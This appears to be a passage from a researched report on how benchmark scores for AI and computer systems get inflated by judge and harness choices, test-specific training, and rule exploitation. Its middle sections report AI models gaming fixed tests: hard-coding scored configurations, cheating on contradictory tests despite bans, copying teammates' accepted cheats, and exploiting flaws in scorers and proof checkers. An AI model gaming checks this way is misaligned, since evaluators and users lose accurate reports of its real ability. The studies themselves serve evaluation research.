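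Judges matter most on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary for this work. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models. They considered about 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences between judges, including their reactions to particular questions and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance, while the prompt's wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. A benchmark owner can therefore get most of the benefit by averaging over a few settings instead of fixing one.

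A common harness does remove some of this error from comparisons between models. If a prompt makes every model do 3 points worse, the ranking stays the same. The harness changes the ranking only when it suits some models better than others. Let $\theta_a$ be model $a$'s average score across harnesses, and let $\gamma_{ah}$ be the extra amount it gains or loses with harness $h$. The difference between models $a$ and $b$ under that harness is

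$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + (\gamma_{ah} - \gamma_{bh}).$$

Messing estimated the standard deviation of $\gamma$ at 3.5 points, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The difference between two models' values of $\gamma$ therefore has a standard deviation of about $3.5\sqrt{2} \approx 5$ points. If these effects are independent and normally distributed, two equally good models will score more than 5 points apart in about three comparisons out of ten, however many tasks the benchmark has.

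Terminal-Bench's error bars include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, whereas Messing's intervals overlap for every pair. Messing's intervals are wider partly because he treats the 89 tasks as a sample of all possible tasks, and that part of the difference would remain even if everyone agreed on a single harness.

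Messing also estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by testing 27 variants and publishing only the best, as happened before the launch of Llama 4. The estimate uses the best-of-K formula and includes only gains due to luck. The table gives these gains in points on the Elo rating scale, which comes from chess.

| How the site decides matches | Small sample (median 163 matches per model) | Typical launch (3,464 votes per model) |
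|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

The estimated gain on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, is 10 points at a typical launch. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of matches, which matters only where models are almost tied. In the paper's discussion, Messing describes the gain as 56 points, but that figure is for a hypothetical version of the site in which one AI judge replaces the voters.

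With a single AI judge, extra matches remove much less of the gain. Messing's estimate assumes that the developer can exploit luck in the judge and prompt as well as in the matches, as it can when it runs an open benchmark itself and tries several configurations. If the benchmark's owner fixes the judge and prompt in advance, the developer can no longer try others, but it can still pick the variant that happens to score best with them.

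### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with one official harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the ARC Prize Foundation gave every model the same standing instructions and allowed no custom software around it. The foundation was concerned that scores would otherwise reflect the intelligence of engineers who build a system for one task, rather than the model's own. Tests with Duke University supported this concern, as Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

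The benchmark's scoring makes memory especially valuable. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. If it fails to retain a rule of the game and has to rediscover it, the extra moves lower its score sharply.

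When OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, one disputed point was whether the foundation had used an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude, The Decoder reported. If so, the two companies' models had the same instructions but different means of keeping track of a long game.

The foundation has since added its Provider Adapter harness, which uses each developer's own memory features. The table compares the two approaches for three OpenAI models.

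| Model | Official or standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run on public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% for GPT-6.2, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it required the adapter. The foundation published the standard-harness figure, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

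GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% score measures how well it plays when it has to write down anything it will need later, so the score depends partly on note-taking skill. The 100% score is more informative for customers who will use OpenAI's memory features.

ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next and had no scratch pad. In that respect, the adapter seems closer to the human test conditions. Whether 70.3% understates the model's ability depends on whether this kind of memory counts as part of the model or as outside help.

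The harness also affects how much other settings matter, as GPT-6 Astra's scores at the low and maximum reasoning levels showed. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% under the standard harness, twice its score at the low level, though each figure comes from a single run. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. At the medium level, the standard run cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the adapter run cost $19,285 and scored 98.4%. The standard harness has a simpler interface but cost more because it did not preserve the model's reasoning, so the model had to repeat more of its work.

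Readers can easily compare figures from different harnesses by mistake. The foundation's summary table gives one score per release, listing 7.78% for GPT-5.6 from the official harness and 99.95% for GPT-6 from the adapter. The 92-point difference over two months therefore partly reflects the change of harness. Comparing the official score of 7.8% with the standard score of 62.7% still shows a large improvement. The standard harness also leaves more room to measure progress, since the top scores in the table no longer separate the leading companies by much, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

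Neither harness measures what a model can do with every kind of help. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The developers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, against its official score of 30.16%. They are promoting their own product, and the scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games.

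The hand-built harness failed in March, but purpose-built systems can sometimes cope with new games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. The foundation hides the private leaderboard's tasks from entrants, so preparation for particular games is a less likely explanation for this result. The result could still reflect preparation for games of this general kind, which no rule about the harness prevents.

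### Training every model for the test

If one model has had more training than another for a type of test, testing both with the same harness preserves its advantage. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposed a remedy called train-before-test, which works like the tune-before-test rule in Chen and colleagues' theory. In its original form, the evaluator fine-tunes each model on the same examples with correct answers.

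If a newer model beats an older one because it is more capable, it should stay ahead after both have trained on the same examples. Its lead should shrink if it had only seen more questions of this type. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that in the earlier experiments, apparent gaps between newer and older models disappeared after this shared training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that related benchmarks often ranked the same models very differently at first, and that shared training made the rankings more consistent.

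This consistency is some evidence that practice had distorted the original rankings, since two tests of arithmetic should favour roughly the same models. The new ranking could still be wrong, because both tests might now favour models that learn quickly from a little training.

The original method needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. MMLU tests general knowledge, but its official training data consists largely of reading comprehension. The mathematics contest AIME has no official training set. An evaluator can also influence the score by choosing the training data, much as they can by choosing the prompt. When Wang and Heckel trained a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

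Wang and Heckel's version, from March 2026, needs only one question with a known answer, plus the test questions without their answers. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model answers the question with the known answer many times and earns a reward when it is correct, which teaches it the format. In the second stage, it answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer serves as the provisional solution, and the model earns a reward each time it gives that answer. The evaluator then scores the trained model on the same test.

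Training on the test questions, even without their answers, might inflate the scores. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

Across a group of open models, the method raised the correlation between rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. It also changed comparisons between base models and versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a reported average advantage of 27 points over the base model. That advantage almost vanished after Wang and Heckel's training, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, stayed ahead.

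Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. This is plausible for base models that mostly failed to give their answers in the right form. One Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500 after training on a single solved example and a set of unanswered questions, which are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. The scores before training came from the original papers, so the test harness may have differed before and after training. Wang and Heckel also limited answers on these tests to 3,072 tokens or fewer, which may have held back models that reason at length. In the Llama comparison, the further-trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra practice, which suggests that something besides familiarity had changed. Reinforcement learning was also one of the methods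 used to produce the further-trained versions, so equal scores after the practice could mean either that the original gains were superficial or that the base models had now received a similar benefit.

The method also revealed medical ability that a direct test missed. MedGemma-3-4B improved from 69.4% to 86% on a clinical diagnosis benchmark. But the first stage was essential for some models. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for a small Qwen model, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. This earned the reward because its answers agreed almost perfectly, but only 25% of them were correct.

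For one very small model on GSM8K, direct testing took 19 minutes, the new method took just over two hours (6.6 times as long), and the original method took more than ten hours (about 32 times as long). Wang and Heckel say that majority voting is unsuitable for writing code because agreement between programs is a poor sign that they work. They also have not tried the method on agents, so it doesn't yet apply to tests such as Terminal-Bench, where the harness is most elaborate.

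Both versions of train-before-test change a model's weights, so they face the same obstacle with closed models as tune-before-test. Wang and Heckel's version also has a second obstacle. If a company did the training itself, it would need the test questions before the test and could then work out the answers. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that depend on secret questions. ARC Prize, for example, makes companies agree not to retain any data from its semi-private tasks.

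### A sealed examination

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional examination, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, that would limit preparation by keeping the test secret. The organisers first publish the rules, including the input format, the scoring and the limits on time and tools. They collect tasks from outside authors, who may not enter models in the same round, and lock the tasks in an encrypted file. They also publish a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. Developers then submit their final models, and the organisers run every model through the same harness. Afterwards, the organisers release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness so that others can check the results.

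Unlike in most held-out tests, the types of task in the examination would also be secret. Birch, the firm in the earlier example, wouldn't know even whether the examination contained arithmetic, so it couldn't train on imitations of the questions. It could still build eight versions, but it would have to choose one before seeing any examination scores, so it couldn't pick the luckiest result.

Cruz and Aji cite two experiments on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, to show why new or better questions matter. When researchers wrote a new set in the same style, some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. Other researchers corrected errors in the original questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had answered the same number of questions wrong on the old version, but on the corrected one Llama got eight times as many wrong as Claude. The first experiment supports keeping the questions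 secret before the test, while the second mainly supports checking them carefully, which is harder when few people may see them beforehand.

A single harness would have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3's. Cruz and Aji's sample rules allow 30 seconds and 1,000 characters of output per question, which could exclude models that reason for several minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, and they propose separate tracks for models alone and for systems with tools. A mistake in the harness would affect every entry, so they would require the organisers to disclose it and rerun all the models. With only a few tasks, the ranking could also depend heavily on which abilities the organisers happened to include.

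Nobody has yet held such an examination. Because old tasks become public, organisers would need new ones for each round, written by authors willing to keep their work secret. Closed models would also be hard to check. A company could promise not to change its model during the examination, and the organisers could repeat some questions to look for inconsistent answers, but they couldn't tell whether the company's servers were secretly passing questions to another model or using forbidden tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore label results for closed models as less certain than those for models the organisers run themselves. Many leading commercial models are closed, so some of the scores buyers care about most would carry that label.

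## Experiments in which AI systems optimise against a fixed test

Most benchmark rules assume that a person is trying to raise the score. Increasingly, an AI system does this instead. It writes a program, reads the result and tries again, often without anyone checking the code between attempts, and it may find ways to score highly that its developer never thought of. Several researchers have given AI systems fixed tests with written rules and then examined what the systems produced.

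### A search for faster programs

Gallego, who proved the limit on how far feedback can inflate a score, also ran an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote programs for an Apple graphics chip to make them faster. There were two suites, one with ten scientific tasks, such as simulating waves, and one with twelve cryptographic tasks. Each program had to handle a range of configurations, such as different grid sizes, given as inputs.

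Each search began with a correct program and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw the best program so far, with its speed and correctness on the scored configurations, and wrote a new version. For three scored configurations, the score was

$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3},$$

where $f_i$ is the program's speed on configuration $i$ as a share of the most the hardware could manage. A wrong answer on any of them made the score zero. The loop kept a new version only if it beat the previous best. After the last round, Gallego ran the surviving program on a hidden configuration that had played no part in the search. Nobody told the models to game the test, and the instructions required programs that worked for any configuration.

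In 53 of the 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the scored configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the program on the hidden configuration was less than 5% faster than the original, slower, or wrong.

### Why the gains disappeared

The table gives one example of each kind of failure, with speeds relative to the original program. The four programs with code for a disclosed configuration passed the hidden test, so they are not among the 16.

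| What happened | Programs | Example: scored speed | Example: hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tuned only for the scored configurations | 9 | 8.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Code that the search never ran gave wrong answers | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| The model wrote code for a disclosed hidden configuration | 4 | 10.4 times | 15.7 times |
| The model chose a method that suited only the scored cases | 3 | 6.9 times | 1.02 times |
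| The hidden configuration left no room to improve | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |

The first example comes from a step in a cryptographic proof. A number called the degree was 2 in every scored configuration and 3 in the hidden one. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast routine for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left every other degree to slower general code.

In the second example, Gemini wrote separate routines for two kinds of arithmetic. The scored configurations used only one of them, and the other contained a slightly wrong constant. In the third, the instructions named the variant of a hash function that Gallego planned to use as the hidden test, and Gemini wrote a fast path for exactly that variant. The fourth task was to sort points into buckets. Gemini's method relied on the points being spread evenly, but in the hidden data one bucket received about 38% of them.

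The last kind of failure is benign. The hidden configuration was already running as fast as the chip's memory allowed, so a better program could not make it run faster.

If the first two kinds count as gaming, 11 of the 53 wins were gamed, or 15 with the four that passed because of the disclosure. However, a model's intent is hard to establish, and the wrong constant looks like an ordinary bug. NIST, the US standards institute, avoids this problem by asking whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The degree-2 program fails that test because the evaluator wanted general code, though it would still be useful to a customer who only needs degree 2.

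Specialised code isn't always a sign of gaming, either. On another task, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for every value listed in the instructions and tuned all of it equally. Its gain carried over, but it was much smaller.

The 30% figure is imprecise. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego worked alone, used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one gave the same result, one produced a similar failure by a different route, and one found no improvement. An AI model assigned the grades, and a second one agreed with it on the exact kind in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program was gamed in 18. The study shows that these failures happen without any instruction to cheat, but not how common they are outside graphics programming.

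### Removing the hidden configuration from the instructions

The instructions for three cryptographic tasks had disclosed the hidden configuration by mistake, so Gallego reran all three models on those tasks with and without the disclosure. Four of the nine final programs contained code written for the hidden configuration when it was disclosed, and that code disappeared from all four when the disclosure was removed. GPT-5.5 did write code for one hidden configuration unprompted, probably because it appears in a public standard, but the model also tuned the alternatives and the gain was real.

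The disclosure clearly caused the hard-coding, but its effect on the results is less certain. Seven of nine programs passed the hidden test with the disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. On one encryption task, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the original speed on the hidden configuration when the instructions disclosed it, and at 0.68 times when they did not. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had concealed a failure to generalise. But on the same task, the other two models' programs failed with the disclosure and passed without it, although neither model had written code for the hidden configuration. With only one run per condition, chance could account for much of these differences.

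### A ban obeyed literally

The instructions for the proof task forbade building configuration values into the program as constants. The winning program read the degree from its input, as required, and switched to the fast routine if the degree was 2. This broke no rule, but it made the program as specialised as one with the constant built in. Gallego's design rule is that contract language does not help, because banning one form of code encourages models to write something equivalent in another form.

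One example can't establish much, and Gallego didn't run the task without the ban or with a clause against giving special treatment to particular values. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did compare wordings in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the task description, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer was 2. A program could pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measured cheating.

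All of the prompts forbade changing the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop and report a flawed test rather than tailor its code to pass it. On short programming problems, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On larger software tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help on those tasks cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option helped far less with Claude Opus 4.1. Wording can therefore greatly reduce cheating, but a rule-writer can't assume that a prompt that works on one model or task will work on another.

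Newer models also break rules they have read. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while citing it in their written reasoning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model sometimes took actions outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden in tests of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with capability. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so evaluators can't rely on models to report cheating.

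### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many AI agents now work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with one faulty test, and was told not to bypass tests and to report any task it couldn't complete. Most could read a record of their teammates' submissions. In the basic version, an automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, four-fifths of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

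In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In a later one, the record was empty, so agents had nothing to copy. Even so, 30 of 68 cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. An accurate description of the scoring was apparently enough to make agents less likely to follow the rule. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

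Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 (34%) cheated. In another experiment, the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

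Timing also mattered. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

The effect varied widely by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can therefore spread through a network, but it is hard to estimate from these results how often it would.

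Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but a cheat can also arise unprompted. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some agents checked the fakes and complained.

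### Flaws in fixed harnesses

Unlike Vaid's deliberately faulty tests, many real harnesses are faulty by accident. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor that searches a benchmark's code for ways to score without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten benchmarks for AI agents, including Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Messing studied. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

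Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Three come from poor separation: the agent works in the same environment as the scoring program, has more permissions than it needs, or can reach the reference answers. Three come from misplaced trust, where the scorer runs code that the agent supplied, accepts test output that the agent could have altered, or uses an AI judge that follows instructions hidden in an answer. The remaining two are loose text matching and scoring logic that gives credit for something easier than the task. Some errors need no exploit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), another audit, cites an earlier checklist's finding that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

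Wang and colleagues told the auditor to look for exploits and let it read the benchmark's code, so its scores show what is possible rather than what ordinary entrants do. Studies of graphics programs give some idea of how often exploits occur when the goal is only speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was calculating with less precision than the task required. Other tricks included interfering with the timing and replaying stored answers. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), where researchers trained a model by rewarding it for speed, 82 of 250 programs initially exploited a flaw in the timing.

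A benchmark's fixed settings can inflate scores more than cheating does. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that compares AI-written graphics programs with the standard software PyTorch. Under the original rules, PyTorch ran without a common hardware speed-up that takes one line of code to enable. With the speed-up enabled and stricter checks for correctness, the average speed of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's. At the middle difficulty level, the faster baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop. Every model had faced the same outdated baseline, so the comparison between models was consistent, but the claim that they beat PyTorch was wrong.

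Repairing a harness is harder than blocking a known exploit. After one round of repairs, almost all of Wang and colleagues' original exploits stopped working, but a fresh audit found new ones. Only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that stayed vulnerable had basic design faults, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. On four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of auditing and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. A stronger auditor might still find exploits in those two.

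### Tests that models can't see or predict

Hiding the tests worked better than forbidding models to exploit them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them stopped them from tampering with the files, though they could still write code that recognised particular test cases. Vaid similarly recommends that teams mark work as "accepted" in their records only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't try this.

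A hidden test also has to vary the property that the program exploits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a program was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5's version checked whether the input had the size used in the benchmark and, if so, returned it unchanged, which was correct only because the benchmark's numbers were never negative. It appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. A hidden test with a different input size would not have revealed the problem, because the program replaced negative numbers correctly at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by keeping the size and changing the numbers.

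Gallego recommends checking the instructions for leaks and choosing hidden configurations that a model can't predict, which is in line with the proof about guessable lists. For example, the few prime numbers in encryption standards are a poor choice even if nobody discloses which one the test uses. AlgoPerf's held-out workloads had the same weakness because they were drawn from published variants. Two of Gallego's hidden grid sizes caught specialised programs only because the sizes weren't powers of two, which the models had prepared for. The program that relied on evenly spread data failed only when the data changed, so unusual sizes would not have exposed it.

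The hidden test must also measure the same quantity as the score. Of Gallego's nine programs tuned for the scored configurations, eight gave correct answers on the hidden one but ran slower than the original, so a check for correctness alone would have passed them. Reading the code is a useful first step, since a simple text search finds explicit checks for particular values. But that search would have missed one of the worst cases, a rewritten routine that contained no such checks but doubled the speed on the scored configurations and cut it to a third on the hidden one.

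Even a good hidden test can become predictable. Zhang and colleagues always used the same four versions of the input: the original numbers, larger ones, smaller ones and ones with the sign reversed. They acknowledge that models could learn to anticipate these, and that a model told which hidden tests it had failed could adjust to them without fixing the underlying fault. They suggest having an AI system read each program and write new tests aimed at its likely weaknesses. This would take more computing but leave models no fixed list of tests to prepare for.

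## Recorded cases of developers exploiting benchmark rules

Gallego and other experimenters could rerun each AI-written program and see where its gains disappeared, but outsiders can seldom do that with a company's benchmark entry. They rely on published logs, comparisons between products and occasional admissions. In several of the best-known cases, the developer broke no written rule.

### One compiler and more than 2,000 processor results

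The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes benchmarks that measure how fast computers run ordinary programs. They do not test AI, but their tuning rules are unusually detailed. SPEC CPU 2017 contains 43 benchmarks in four suites. SPEC supplies the source code, which testers may change only in rare cases. Testers choose the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, and the compiler's options, called flags.

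SPEC (2020) requires every published result to include a base figure. For base, the tester uses the same compiler and flags for all programs in a suite that share a programming language, except for approved flags that a program needs to work on a particular system. The tester may add a peak figure, with flags chosen separately for each program. Peak also allows feedback-directed optimisation, in which the compiler builds a program, records how it runs on a training input and uses that record to build a faster version. The base figure is for users who want speed but don't want to tune each program. AlgoPerf's researchers similarly compared the best single setting for all tasks with the best setting for each.

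For both base and peak results, any method that speeds up the benchmarks must also produce correct code for a larger class of programs and make those faster. Flags may not contain the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation that happens to help its benchmarks from one that targets only them. It has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, although its members review results before they appear on its website.

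In early 2024, SPEC attached a warning to many results that relied on Intel's compiler. The standard wording appears on a result page for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023). SPEC ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the code and data in xalancbmk, a benchmark that converts XML documents into other formats, to perform a "transformation that has narrow applicability". SPEC did not explain what the transformation did.

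Nothing in the xFusion server's flags looks suspicious. The company reported only a base result and compiled all the C++ programs with identical optimisation flags, as the rules require. The specialisation was inside the compiler, so a rule about flags did not cover it. SPEC relied instead on the broader rule that a method must help other programs.

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* relays an estimate from the technology site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That is a lot for one benchmark out of ten. The overall score is a geometric mean, so if one program runs $f$ times as fast, the score rises by a factor of $f^{1/10}$. For a 9% rise,

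$$f = 1.09^{10} \approx 2.4.$$

The compiler would therefore have had to make xalancbmk run about 2.4 times as fast.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports a large effect on xalancbmk. It compares an affected result from an HPE server with one from a newer Dell server, whose chips had the same number of cores, almost the same core design and higher clock speeds. The Dell result used a later compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten benchmarks but much slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison can't give an exact figure, and ServeTheHome puts the overall gain only in single digits.

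SPEC's warning does not give the number of affected results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported well over 2,000, after checking about 100 records by hand. The site raised its count to more than 2,500 the next day, and Tom's Hardware later reported more than 2,600.

Intel built the compiler version used for the xFusion result on 16 March 2022, SPEC published the result on 11 April 2023, and the page with the warning dates from 29 January 2024. Buyers could therefore have relied on the result for more than nine months, and the compiler had existed for over 22 months. SPEC may have found the problem long before it warned the public. Intel's version 2023.2.3 no longer contained the optimisation when the warnings appeared, so ServeTheHome suspected that the people involved had settled the matter some time before. SPEC did not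 state in its warning who found the problem or when.

SPEC stopped publishing results that use the optimisation but kept the old ones in its database for historical reference. News reports called those results invalid, which goes further than SPEC did. Its warning does not label them "non-compliant", although its rules allow it to. The companies that submitted the results were mostly server makers using a commercial compiler, and they may not have known what the compiler did.

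Intel's intent is also uncertain. A reader of ServeTheHome suggested that compilers gradually become tuned to benchmarks because their makers run the same tests on every new version. If so, the overfitting would be unintentional. SPEC referred to advance knowledge of both the code and the data, which makes an accident less likely but does not rule it out.

SPEC has since released a successor suite, CPU 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers*, compiler makers still have plenty of room to optimise for it within the rules.

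### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has few settings that a rule could fix, and developers influence their ranking mainly through the model they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, documents 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before launching Llama 4 in April 2025.

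The Arena permitted private testing, so Meta broke no rule by doing a lot of it. Messing estimates that picking the luckiest of 27 variants adds only about 10 rating points for a typical launch. Meta probably gained more by advertising the Arena score of an experimental version customised for conversation, rather than the score of the model it released for download. The experimental version ranked second, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd when the Arena later added it.

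Meta's launch announcement said that the score belonged to an experimental version, but many readers missed this. The score became controversial when users found that the downloadable model answered differently. The Arena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and had interpreted its policy in a way the site did not expect. The policy was evidently loose enough to be read differently. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible.

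When Singh and colleagues criticised private testing a few weeks later, the Arena replied that any developer could submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests did not make the site unfair to others. Singh and colleagues disputed that access had been equal in practice. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a reason to look closely and an interest in the outcome. Equal access would not make the scores accurate, because if every company published the best of 27 variants, every score would be too high even if the competition were fair.

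Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Combining scores this way can mislead readers even if every score is correct. Suppose one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 60% and 80%. A table with only the better score on each benchmark would make it look as if one model scores 80% on both, though neither version does.

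Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark is strong evidence because LeCun held a senior position at the company, but it does not identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect. A rule that all advertised scores must come from one model that customers can obtain would have prevented the practice, while requiring the same prompt and settings for every model would not.

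### Offline tuning in Parameter Golf

Parameter Golf, OpenAI's 2026 contest for training small language models, sets strict limits on the finished entry but very few restrictions on its development. The code and compressed model may total at most 16,000,000 bytes. Training may last up to ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and scoring another ten. During development, entrants may use any hardware and as many runs as they like to tune the optimizer or search for a better model design. OpenAI offered $1 million in computing credits, which reduced the advantage of richer entrants but did not remove it.

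Entrants still may not secretly try many random starting points and submit the luckiest result. To screen out luck, OpenAI requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and the entrant must supply enough training runs to show this at a significance level of 1%.

This test works only if entrants submit all their attempts. Suppose an entry is not good enough to qualify, but each batch of runs has a 1% chance of passing by luck. An entrant who tries 100 batches has a

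$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of getting at least one that passes. The entrant can then submit that batch with complete logs and leave out the other 99. A reviewer who reruns the code with the same random seeds may well get the same result, so reproducibility is a weak defence against this trick.

Entrants can also win through a mistake in the scoring. The contest measures the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and fewer is better. Because the score is per byte, entrants can use their own tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. But if a faulty tokenizer counts 1% too many bytes, a true score of 1.200 appears as about 1.188. That difference is larger than the margin required for a record, although the model has not improved. OpenAI therefore examines entries with new tokenizers more carefully and disqualifies those that gain from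 such bugs.

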